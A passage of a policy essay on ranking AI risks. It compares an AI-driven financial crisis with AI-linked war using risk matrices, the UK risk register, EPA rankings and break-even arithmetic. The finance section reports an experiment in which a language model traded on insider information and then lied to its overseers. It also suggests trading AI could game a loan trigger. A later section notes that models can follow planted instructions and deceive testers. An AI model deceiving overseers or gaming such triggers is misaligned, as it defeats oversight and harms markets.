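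The problem comes from the shape of the cells. Risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a less likely risk has to be more severe to be as large. Cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts through cells. Narrower bands reduce the errors but can't remove them.

Cox then set out three conditions for a sensible grid, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one. A risk that becomes steadily more likely and more severe must pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red. Risks of equal size should get the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes.

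Cox proved that a grid can meet all three conditions only if its whole bottom row and left column are green. The bottom row holds the least likely risks, with likelihoods down to zero. Even a catastrophe in that row has to be green, because a catastrophe with almost no chance of happening is a tiny risk. An official who colours the catastrophe cell in that row red to draw attention to nuclear war will also give top priority to some risks that are smaller than others marked green. But Cox defines risk as likelihood times impact, so the proof doesn't refute someone who deliberately gives catastrophes extra weight.

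Grids may misrank risks less often in practice than in theory. Vatanpour and colleagues tested one on 12 infections that people could catch from blood transfusions in Canada, where the more severe infections were indeed rarer. The grid ranked the real infections correctly, and the researchers got a reversal only by generating extra data points. However, the largest risk in the "low" category was a thousand times the smallest. They conclude that grids should inform decisions but not drive them.

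### Where the UK's risk register puts AI

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of an internal government assessment, and its latest edition came out in July 2026. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The register's grid has five bands of impact, from minor to catastrophic, and five of likelihood: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2–1, 1–5, 5–25 and above 25 per cent.

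Officials assess attacks over two years and accidents over five, because threats from attackers can change faster. A risk with a 2 per cent chance each year has about a 4 per cent chance over two years and 10 per cent over five, so it would fall into a lower likelihood band as an attack than as an accident. Each entry also describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. This is sensible for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, but it makes the register a poor guide to tail risk.

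AI has no cell of its own. The UK government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security, the economy or people's way of life. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 such risks separately from the register. In the register, AI appears mainly as something that makes other risks worse, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guide to the new edition describes several digital additions, including a cyberattack on water infrastructure, but no loss-of-control scenario.

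Treating AI as a contributing cause keeps officials from counting the same cyberattack under two headings. But the register doesn't show how much of each entry comes from AI, so readers can't tell whether AI adds more risk in finance or in the military. For example, the guide lists a nuclear miscalculation between other countries among the most significant risks without separating out AI's share. The chronic category also suits a slow loss of skill better than an AI system that escapes its developer's control in an afternoon.

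### The EPA compares 31 problems

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished comparing 31 environmental problems that had little in common, from radon gas in homes to global warming. About 75 of the agency's managers and experts worked on the comparison for nine months, according to Morgenstern's *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). Morgenstern directed the agency's policy analysis office, which published the study, so his account isn't independent.

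The experts ranked the problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and harms to welfare such as poor visibility and damaged materials. They never combined the four rankings, and no problem ranked high on all four or low on all four. Radon ranked high for health but low for ecosystems, and global warming was the reverse. A single list would have required the EPA to decide how much damage to a wetland equals a case of cancer, a judgment the experts had no special authority to make.

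The study also found that the agency's actual work matched these rankings poorly. The EPA put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites, which ranked medium or low, and little into radon and global warming. Its priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates.

That didn't prove that the EPA was wasting its money. The experts had assessed the risks that remained under existing controls, so water pollution from factories may have looked small because the agency had worked hard to reduce it. They also didn't consider how easy each risk would be to reduce. Morgenstern suspected that the first steps, such as research, on a large, neglected problem would be very cost-effective, but admitted he had not done the analysis to support this.

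EPA's scientific advisers later reviewed the study in *Reducing Risk* (1990). They acknowledged that the rankings rested on incomplete data and new techniques, and valued the study less for the rankings than for making the agency compare risks at all. Their first recommendation was that the agency target the greatest opportunities to reduce risk.

A government comparing AI risks could follow the example of the four separate rankings, and rank pathways by deaths, by lost output and by damage to institutions before combining the results. If one pathway came near the top of all three lists, ministers could give it priority without agreeing on the monetary value of a life.

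### Ranking risks by discussion

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later developed a more careful way for groups to rank risks. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) points out that earlier exercises described each risk differently, which made comparison hard, and that nobody had checked whether a second group would produce a similar ranking.

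In one ranking method, experts first define the risks and choose the attributes that matter, such as expected deaths, the worst single event and the quality of the scientific evidence. They then write a summary sheet for each risk in a standard format. Members of the public or officials study the sheets, rank the risks individually and discuss them as a group. The participants therefore make the value judgements, using facts supplied by the experts.

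Researchers tested the deliberative method on 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary school. The companion study, *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001), found that risk managers' rankings were fairly consistent and that the managers largely agreed on the order. When the method was later applied to ten homeland security hazards, members of the public were more concerned about natural disasters than about terrorism.

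These results show that people can produce a stable ranking of very different harms. They are weaker evidence that the method would work for AI, because schools have accident records but there are no records of AI-assisted nuclear crises. If every summary sheet overstates the chance of such a crisis, a group can agree on the wrong order. Participants also struggle to compare more than about 14 risks at once, so somebody has to shorten the list first, and whoever does has a large influence on the ranking.

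### Breaking the tie between the crisis and the war

The crisis and the war tied at an expected loss of $1 trillion each. The next table shows which would rank first if the analyst changed one input tenfold and kept the others the same.

| Input | Starting value | If it is a tenth as large | If it is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the crisis | 20% | War first | Impossible (200%) |
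| Cost of the crisis | $5 trillion | War first | Crisis first |
| Chance of the war | 0.1% | Crisis first | War first |
| Deaths in the war | 100 million | Crisis first | War first |
| Value of preventing a death | $10 million | Crisis first | War first |

A tenfold change in any input breaks the tie and makes one expected loss ten times the other, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone which input is decisive. That depends on which of these changes are consistent with the evidence.

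The ranking depends most on how much AI adds to the chance of war, because the other inputs have tighter limits. A crisis that cost $50 trillion would destroy about 40 per cent of a year's world output, and that is already far more than any of the Dallas estimates of what the 2008 crisis cost the United States. The official American value of preventing a death has risen by about half since 2012, far less than tenfold. The number of deaths could easily differ by a factor of ten, but the largest wars are presumably less likely than smaller ones, which offsets some of the difference. The added chance of war could vary much more. In the earlier false-alarm example, quadrupling the probability of each step made the whole chain more than 250 times as likely.

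The analyst can turn this into a question that ministers can debate, by calculating how likely the war would have to be for the two risks to tie:

Break-even chance of war = (chance of crisis × cost of crisis) ÷ (deaths × value per death)

With the starting values, the break-even chance of war is (0.2 × $5 trillion) ÷ $1,000 trillion, or 0.1 per cent. But 20 per cent is very high for the added chance of a crisis due to AI, since it is roughly the five-year chance of a crisis from all causes in the earlier example. If AI raised the yearly chance from 4 to 5 per cent, it would add only about 4 percentage points over five years, and the break-even chance of war would be about 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000.

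The superforecasters' estimate implied about a 0.24 per cent chance of a large nuclear war, from all causes, in any five-year period. The war would rank first if AI raised that chance by more than about a twelfth, or by more than about a sixtieth using the experts' higher estimate. Both groups were forecasting wars that kill at least 10 million people. A war that kills 100 million is less likely, so AI would have to raise its chance by somewhat more than these fractions for it to rank first.

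### Ranges and groups of equal priority

Suppose the analyst puts the expected loss from the crisis at between $0.1 trillion and $1 trillion, with a best guess of $0.3 trillion, and the expected loss from the war at between $0.02 trillion and $5 trillion, with a best guess of $0.4 trillion. If she ranked the two by best guess, the war would come first, but a minister who saw only the ranking would not know that a small change in one guess could reverse it.

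If voice fraud against bank customers adds $5 billion to $10 billion over the same period, it ranks below both. The analyst can therefore report the crisis and the war as a higher group and the fraud as a lower one. To choose within the higher group, the government can consider how much its team could change each one, or split a large programme between the two.

The US Department of Homeland Security used a version of the Carnegie Mellon method to sort threats as different as smuggling and crop pests. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes the aim as agreement on which threats stand out from the rest. This is a more modest goal than a complete ranking, but it is often enough for a budget decision.

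Groups can have the same faults as a grid if officials set the boundaries before they estimate the risks. With a boundary at $0.35 trillion, the crisis and the war would fall into different groups despite being almost equal. It is better to estimate the ranges first and separate the risks where there is a clear gap. If there is no clear gap, the evidence doesn't support separate groups.

### When one risk sets off another

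Ranking each risk separately underrates disasters that can cause other disasters. For example, suppose an AI-assisted attack on the power grid has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would cost £10 billion directly, an expected loss of £0.5 billion. A major bank run has a 4 per cent chance and would cost £200 billion, an expected loss of £8 billion. The grid attack looks minor by comparison, but its expected loss leaves out the cost of any bank run it might cause.

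But suppose a long power cut also had a 30 per cent chance of starting the bank run, because customers could not reach their money. Attacks on the power grid would then account for 1.5 of the 4 percentage points. Preventing them would save £0.5 billion directly and another £3 billion in expected losses from bank runs, seven times the original figure. The power grid would therefore move above a risk with a separate expected loss of £2 billion.

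Adding that £3 billion to the total would count it twice, because the £8 billion for bank runs already includes it. The expected loss from both risks together is still £8.5 billion, but the £3 billion changes how much of that loss the government could avoid by protecting the power grid. The analyst therefore needs one figure for the total expected loss, which counts each loss once, and another for each measure, which counts every loss the measure would prevent.

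The UK register covers some of these links. Its guide describes how a national power cut could quickly bring down water, communications and transport, and the government also prepares for consequences that many disasters share. Professional Security criticised the 2023 edition for using the word "cascading" only twice in relation to linked failures. A grid shows such links poorly because each risk is a separate entry.

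Two risks can also share a cause, such as a new AI model that helps attackers everywhere. If the same model made cyberattacks on hospitals and banks possible, a government would be much more likely to face both emergencies at once, with the same few specialists to deal with them. Calculating each risk's expected loss separately would not account for this.

### When to find out more first

More information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the team of twenty would prevent £40 million of losses a year by working on finance. Military work has a 30 per cent chance of preventing £100 million a year and a 70 per cent chance of preventing only £10 million, which averages £37 million. Based on current information, the team should work on finance.

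If the government could first learn which military figure was right, it would send the team to the military in the good case and to finance in the bad case. The average would rise to 0.3 × £100 million + 0.7 × £40 million = £58 million, so learning this is worth up to £18 million a year. If the bad military case were £45 million instead of £10 million, learning this would be worth nothing, because military work would be the better choice in both cases.

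Sending two of the twenty to investigate for six months, as in the earlier small-trial example, would take only £2 million of work away from finance.

Learning the chance of war would help most in comparing the crisis with the war, but no team can measure it in six months. A team with access to the defence ministry could find out whether the ministry plans to use AI in nuclear warning, and whether officers would have a second set of sensors to check an alarm. Either answer could move the estimate by more than the small gap between the best guesses for the two risks. A more precise value for a statistical life would be easier to get but much less likely to change where the team should go.

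## The arguments for putting finance or the military first

Whether the financial crisis or the war ranks first depends mostly on how much AI adds to the chance of war, which nobody will be able to measure soon. People who argue for one domain therefore tend to argue from its general features, such as how fast markets move or how secretive armies are. Most of them also don't compare the two domains. Gary Gensler, a former US financial regulator, warned about AI in finance, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warns about AI in weapons, but neither argued that his subject should come first. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, comes closest, because he has compared markets and battlefields directly. Putting either domain first requires premises beyond the danger itself, and the best-known advocates leave some of these out.

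### The case for finance

A strong version of the argument goes like this:

1. Money and securities are mostly digital records, so AI can act on them without a factory or a weapon.
2. Financial firms already use AI widely, and competition pushes them to give it more authority.
3. Financial crises recur, so AI only has to make a familiar disaster more likely or more severe.
4. A crisis harms nearly everyone, including people who own no shares.
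5. Regulators have the legal power to act now.
6. Extra effort would therefore prevent more harm in finance within five years than in the military.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has called finance "the ideal field for AI because it's only data". A fund mostly needs computers to run ten thousand more copies of a trading program, whereas an air force has to buy motors and batteries to add that many drones. Harari worries that AI could invent financial products that no human understands, and he cites the crisis of 2007–08, when banks held complicated debt securities that few people could value.

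*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) also cites an experiment in which researchers told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profit, then gave it private information. The model traded on it illegally and gave its human overseers a false account of what it had done. It could do this with only permission to trade and no physical abilities.

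But digital records also make some financial harm easy to undo, whereas a missile strike can't be reversed. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades, covering 5.5 million shares, at prices more than 60 per cent away from their level just before the worst of the fall, according to IT Brew (2025). That threshold left large losses in place, since a share worth $40 before the crash had to sell for less than $16 to qualify. If thirty funds' AI systems had sold it down to $30, those trades would have stood, so cancellation is a poor remedy for herding.

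The premise about adoption is true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because few firms let AI trade on its own authority. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that to change, because firms that keep people in charge of each decision lose business to firms that don't. This is plausible, but it doesn't show when the change would happen.

In October 2023, Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said it was "nearly unavoidable" that AI would lead to a crisis within a decade unless regulators intervened quickly, according to PYMNTS. That decade runs to 2033, so he could be right even if nothing happens in the next five years. He was also trying to build support for a rule his agency had proposed, as The Washington Times (2023) pointed out. That is a reason not to treat his warning as a neutral forecast, although it doesn't make him wrong.

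The recurrence of financial crises strengthens the argument for putting finance first, because even a small effect of AI on their frequency would be costly. If AI adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a crisis that costs $5 trillion, the expected loss rises by $50 billion a year. If it adds a tenth of a point, the increase is $5 billion. We can't tell from history which is closer. The crises of 1929 and 2008, when cited as reasons to work on AI, are mostly evidence of the risk that exists without it. Danielsson and Uthemann, who are among the most worried economists in this field, concede that AI "does not appear to pose fundamental threats to financial stability" and works through weaknesses that already exist.

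A financial crisis harms even people who own no shares, mainly through job losses, so governments insure deposits and let central banks lend in an emergency. A sceptic can fairly object that a domain with such protections needs extra help less than one without them.

But the backstops work only if people have time to use them. Danielsson and Uthemann expect much faster crises, so they propose central bank loans that start automatically when market indicators cross a set level. Suppose a shock hits on a Tuesday morning and a bank's AI system has to decide whether to sell. With automatic loans already promised, the system can expect other banks to hold, so its best choice is to hold too. But if the loans depend on a committee meeting on Wednesday, it does better by selling before the others.

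Banks may take more risk if they know they will automatically get loans. Danielsson and Uthemann would limit this by setting the collateral requirements in advance. A trading system might also learn to push an indicator past the level that triggers a loan. Still, the proposal helps the case for working on finance because it gives a new team something specific to design.

Regulators may be less able to act now than their legal powers suggest. Gensler called the problem hard because "most of our regulation is about individual institutions", whereas herding happens across many firms at once. He also noted that much of the technology comes from companies the SEC doesn't regulate. Later officials may also choose not to use the powers they have. In June 2025, after Gensler had left, the SEC withdrew its proposed rule, although that rule dealt with conflicts of interest and would have done little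 about herding.

Danielsson and Uthemann add that supervisors still rely largely on PDF reports, periodic inspections and meetings. Meanwhile, a firm's AI can search for forms of borrowing that the rules treat lightly, perhaps through derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The two suggest connecting supervisors' AI systems to firms' systems. Supervisors could then run a stress test at any time by asking how each firm's AI would respond to a hypothetical shock, without collecting the firm's data. Nobody knows yet whether the answers would match what the systems do in a real panic.

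Critics also object that AI risk in finance already gets plenty of attention, for example in the letter to the G20 that the FSB summarised in August 2026. But that summary covers cyber risk, not herding, in which AI models sell at the same time. The objection is therefore a good argument against adding another team on bank cyber security, but a much weaker one against adding a team on herding.

The case for putting finance first rests mainly on the claim that regulators can act, because finance has a smaller worst case than the military and AI's contribution to the risk is unknown. A few trials could disprove this claim. Supervisors' tests would be of little use if firms' systems behaved differently in the next sharp market fall, or if supervisors found thirty firms ready to sell the same bonds and had no lawful way to make them change. The case would also fail, regardless of what regulators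 could do, if AI systems from many firms responded to the same bad news with about as many orders to buy as to sell, because herding would then add little risk.

### The case for the military

The argument for military AI is simpler at first sight, but it needs more premises than its advocates usually state:

1. The worst outcomes would kill far more people than any financial crisis.
2. Nobody could undo them.
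3. Rivalry and secrecy push armed forces to use AI before they have good reason to trust it.
4. No authority above the states involved can stop a fight or enforce a rule.
5. AI adds enough to the chance of a major war within five years for that severity to matter.
6. Extra effort now would reduce the added risk.
7. Military AI should therefore come first.

In September 2025, Guterres told the Security Council that "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", according to the UN record of the meeting. He and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war, both spend much of their effort on autonomous weapons, most of which are drones and missiles with ordinary explosives. Hardly anyone disputes that a nuclear war would be worse than a banking crisis, but an advocate who wants to count deaths from a nuclear war in the case for putting the military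 first has to explain how errors by these weapons would lead to one.

Some arguments for putting the military first don't depend on the number of deaths. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that machines that kill without human control are "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable", according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. At the same meeting, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric said that people must judge every attack even if a machine could apply the laws of war exactly, as Elbalad News' *الصليب الأحمر يحذر* reports. If they are right, that is a strong reason to ban certain weapons but a weaker reason to put military AI first in a ranking by expected harm, because using a weapon can be wrong in itself even if it kills few people.

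The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). These demands are also narrower than a campaign against military AI.

The advocates worry that permanent harm could come gradually as well as through a sudden disaster. In a joint statement covered by Al-Monitor (2026), Guterres and Spoljaric urged governments to set limits "before these weapons proliferated beyond control". In November, Spoljaric warned against waiting until military AI is too widespread, entrenched or powerful for anyone to control. These warnings are a good reason to start work early, but they don't show how much harm the weapons would do.

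In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre illustrates the pressure from rivalry with a question from Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, about what to do if a competitor's machines make worse decisions but make them faster. Suppose one navy's drones take ten seconds to fire because an officer must approve, while another navy's drones decide in a tenth of a second but are wrong more often. In a close fight, the more careful navy could lose its drones before they fired. Its admirals may then stop requiring an officer's approval, even if they would prefer that both sides required it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI for this kind of speed advantage.

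Scharre himself doubts part of the arms-race story. According to his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, he estimates that AI takes up about 1 per cent of the US defence budget and sees a competition over who can adopt the technology well. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he blames bureaucracy and slow purchasing for holding back military AI. He also describes how an accident made the army more cautious. After a Patriot system shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively stopped using the Patriot for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

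Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that kill their own side, so rivalry doesn't remove all caution. They have much less reason to be careful when the victims are foreign civilians and the errors are kept secret.

Warfare differs from finance most clearly in having no higher authority. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre noted that "battlefields lack these fail-safes", meaning trading halts, and warned of a "flash war" in which machines on both sides escalate before people can stop them. The UN talks on autonomous weapons had the same weakness. Even a call from 163 states in October 2026 didn't produce a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

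An authority doesn't guarantee safety, though. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that the 2010 flash crash happened in a tightly regulated market, and argues that human investors made the fall worse by selling. Rivals can also agree on rules without an authority over them. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other, and their navies met regularly to discuss incidents.

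Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic but circuit breakers are vital. For example, two navies could program their drones to stop firing after the first exchange unless an officer renewed the order, though each would want proof that the other's drones would stop too. In *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* (Harvard International Review), he asks where there is "room for agreement between the United States, Russia, and China". That is probably a more useful question for the next five years than whether a world authority will appear.

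The premise about probability is the weakest, at least for autonomous weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it might take "several decades" before war moves too fast for people to follow. Guterres and Spoljaric, quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, insist that these weapons are "not part of a distant future". Some weapons can already choose targets, and navies have had automatic missile defences since at least the 1980s. Both claims can still be right, because a flash war needs thousands of such weapons to face each other with nobody able to intervene. If Scharre is right about the timing, a near-term ranking shouldn't give that danger much weight. Liao, who also wants limits on military AI, told VOA that researchers still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start a war.

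That leaves nuclear weapons, where critics reply that the major nuclear powers already promise human control. The promise helps, but a government can keep it without giving the person in control the time and the second source of evidence that helped Petrov in 1983. He had time to call the operators of ground radars, who saw nothing. He later said that even then he thought the odds that the attack was real were about even.

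Critics also argue that AI may add only a tiny chance of nuclear war. Even a tiny increase could be enough to put the military first, since the break-even figure in the earlier comparison was only about 1 in 5,000 over five years. The two sides therefore have to argue about whether AI adds more or less than that, and stories about near misses can't establish that it adds more.

The size of a danger also doesn't show that a given team can reduce it. If 163 states couldn't get a mandate for binding rules, a small charity is unlikely to get one by repeating the request.

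The argument that the military domain is more dangerous depends on how much AI adds to the probability of a major war. Evidence that would refute it is hard to get. Nuclear states could let trusted inspectors confirm that an independent source checks every AI-based warning before it reaches a leader, and that intelligence software cannot raise the alert level on its own. Skilled forecasters could estimate the chance of war with and without AI, and find a difference well below the break-even figure. In deciding where to send a team, the premise about influence matters just as much, and it would be false if the defence ministry refused the team any access.

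### How war and financial crises feed each other

War and financial crises can each set off the other, though both arguments rely on treating them separately, and governments dealt with this long before AI. On 31 July 1914, four days before Britain entered the First World War, the London Stock Exchange closed because so many investors wanted to sell. It stayed closed until January 1915. The government extended a bank holiday to prevent a run, then guaranteed the Bank of England against losses on debts that foreign borrowers could no longer pay. In its August 2026 summary, the FSB also cited the conflict in the Middle East as background to its warning about fragile markets, though it didn't claim that the conflict had caused a crisis.

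A state can also attack its enemy's banks. On 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers flooded two large Ukrainian banks with internet traffic, and customers had trouble using online services. Britain and the United States blamed Russian military intelligence. The attack did little lasting damage.

NotPetya, a Russian cyberweapon released in 2017, disabled computers in Ukraine, including those of banks, then spread around the world and caused $10 billion of damage, according to CNAS. A few years earlier, Stuxnet, a weapon aimed at Iranian nuclear equipment, infected computers in 150 countries, but its designers had built in safeguards that prevented damage elsewhere.

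Parties can disagree about whether such an attack counts as an act of war. After NotPetya, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who refused to pay because its policies excluded warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. Governments have not settled the question. In July 2026, the ICRC urged states to agree on how the laws of war apply to cyber operations, with particular attention to civilian data and critical digital infrastructure, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026).

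Financial trouble can weaken a state in the middle of a conflict. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 to take control of the Suez Canal, investors sold pounds and Britain's reserves fell quickly. Britain needed an international loan, which the United States blocked until Britain agreed to withdraw. Historians disagree about how much the run on the pound mattered compared with diplomatic pressure, but the run gave Washington a way to stop a war without using force. A hostile state could use a similar weakness to stop its rival from defending an ally.

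None of these cases needed AI, so they are evidence that the links exist, but not that AI adds much to them. AI could add to them mainly by making attacks cheaper and reactions faster. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that states could use AI to attack a rival's financial system while denying responsibility. The defenders have to watch the whole system because the attacker needs to find only one weakness.

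False news can also set off rapid market activity. Borch describes the "hack crash" of 2013, in which a fake Twitter update had this effect. The message came from the Associated Press's hacked account and reported explosions at the White House. Prices recovered within minutes once people knew the report was false. Such a report would have been harder to check during a real military crisis.

Deniability could make such an attack more dangerous than the attacker intends. Suppose two states are close to war and card payments stop working in one of them. The cause might be a faulty update, a criminal gang or the other state. If the other state is innocent, it has no easy way to prove that, and a frightened government may not wait for the investigation. Finding the cause can be slow even in peacetime, in a market that keeps detailed records of every trade. After the 2010 flash crash, US authorities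 took almost five years to have a British trader arrested for market manipulation, and Borch notes that people still doubted whether his trades could have caused it.

The chance that a financial attack leads to war matters more to the ranking than the chance that a war damages the financial system. War would rank as extremely severe even without financial damage, but a small chance of war could change how severe an attack on payments looks. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a war that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, that adds an expected loss of $10 billion, as much as all the damage NotPetya did. Advocates of putting either domain first could count that $10 billion in its favor, but the total should include it only once.

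### The case against ranking domains

Some people would reply to both cases that governments shouldn't rank finance against the military at all. One version of this view is that people should work where they can do the most. Suppose a government has ten bank examiners and ten military engineers, each of whom does five units of useful work in their own field and one in the other. If the government sends all twenty to military AI because it ranks higher, it gets 60 units of work, compared with 100 if they stay in their own fields. Moving an examiner to the military makes sense only if a unit of military work prevents more than five times as much harm as a unit of work in finance.

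This argument is good for people who already have jobs but much weaker for new funding. A government that plans to train a hundred specialists over the next three years has to choose what to train them in. The current division of staff may also reflect old priorities, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's did in 1987. So somebody has to compare the domains occasionally, even if most employees never need to.

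Another version is that governments should work on causes of risk that the domains share. The faults that Scharre lists in language models would matter to a bank as much as to an army. The models make things up, tend to agree with the user, carry hidden biases and can follow malicious instructions planted in their data. Some models have also deceived people in tests. A bank and an army may buy the same model, so a developer that fixed one of these faults could make both safer.

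CNAS describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that suggests a limit to this approach. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude model without guardrails, while the company's head warned against using it for domestic mass surveillance and for autonomous weapons that select human targets. A military customer may demand that a developer remove a safeguard that a bank would want to keep.

Some shared causes also need different remedies in different domains. Fast systems that react to each other could cause both a flash crash and a flash war, but a trading halt helps only with the crash. A developer could remove every fault on Scharre's list and herding would still be a danger, because it isn't a fault in any one model. A government with a limited budget would also still have to rank the shared causes, for instance when choosing whether to address planted instructions or deception.

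The argument for dividing the work depends on how hard it is for people to move between fields. It would be much weaker if a bank examiner could learn to test targeting software in six months and the defence ministry would give her clearance. The argument for shared causes depends on how much of the harm in both domains comes from faults in the models. Investigators could check this by sorting a few hundred incidents from banks and armies by cause. If most of the harm came from firms selling at the same time, or from officers who had no time to check a target, better models would help less than separate work in each domain.
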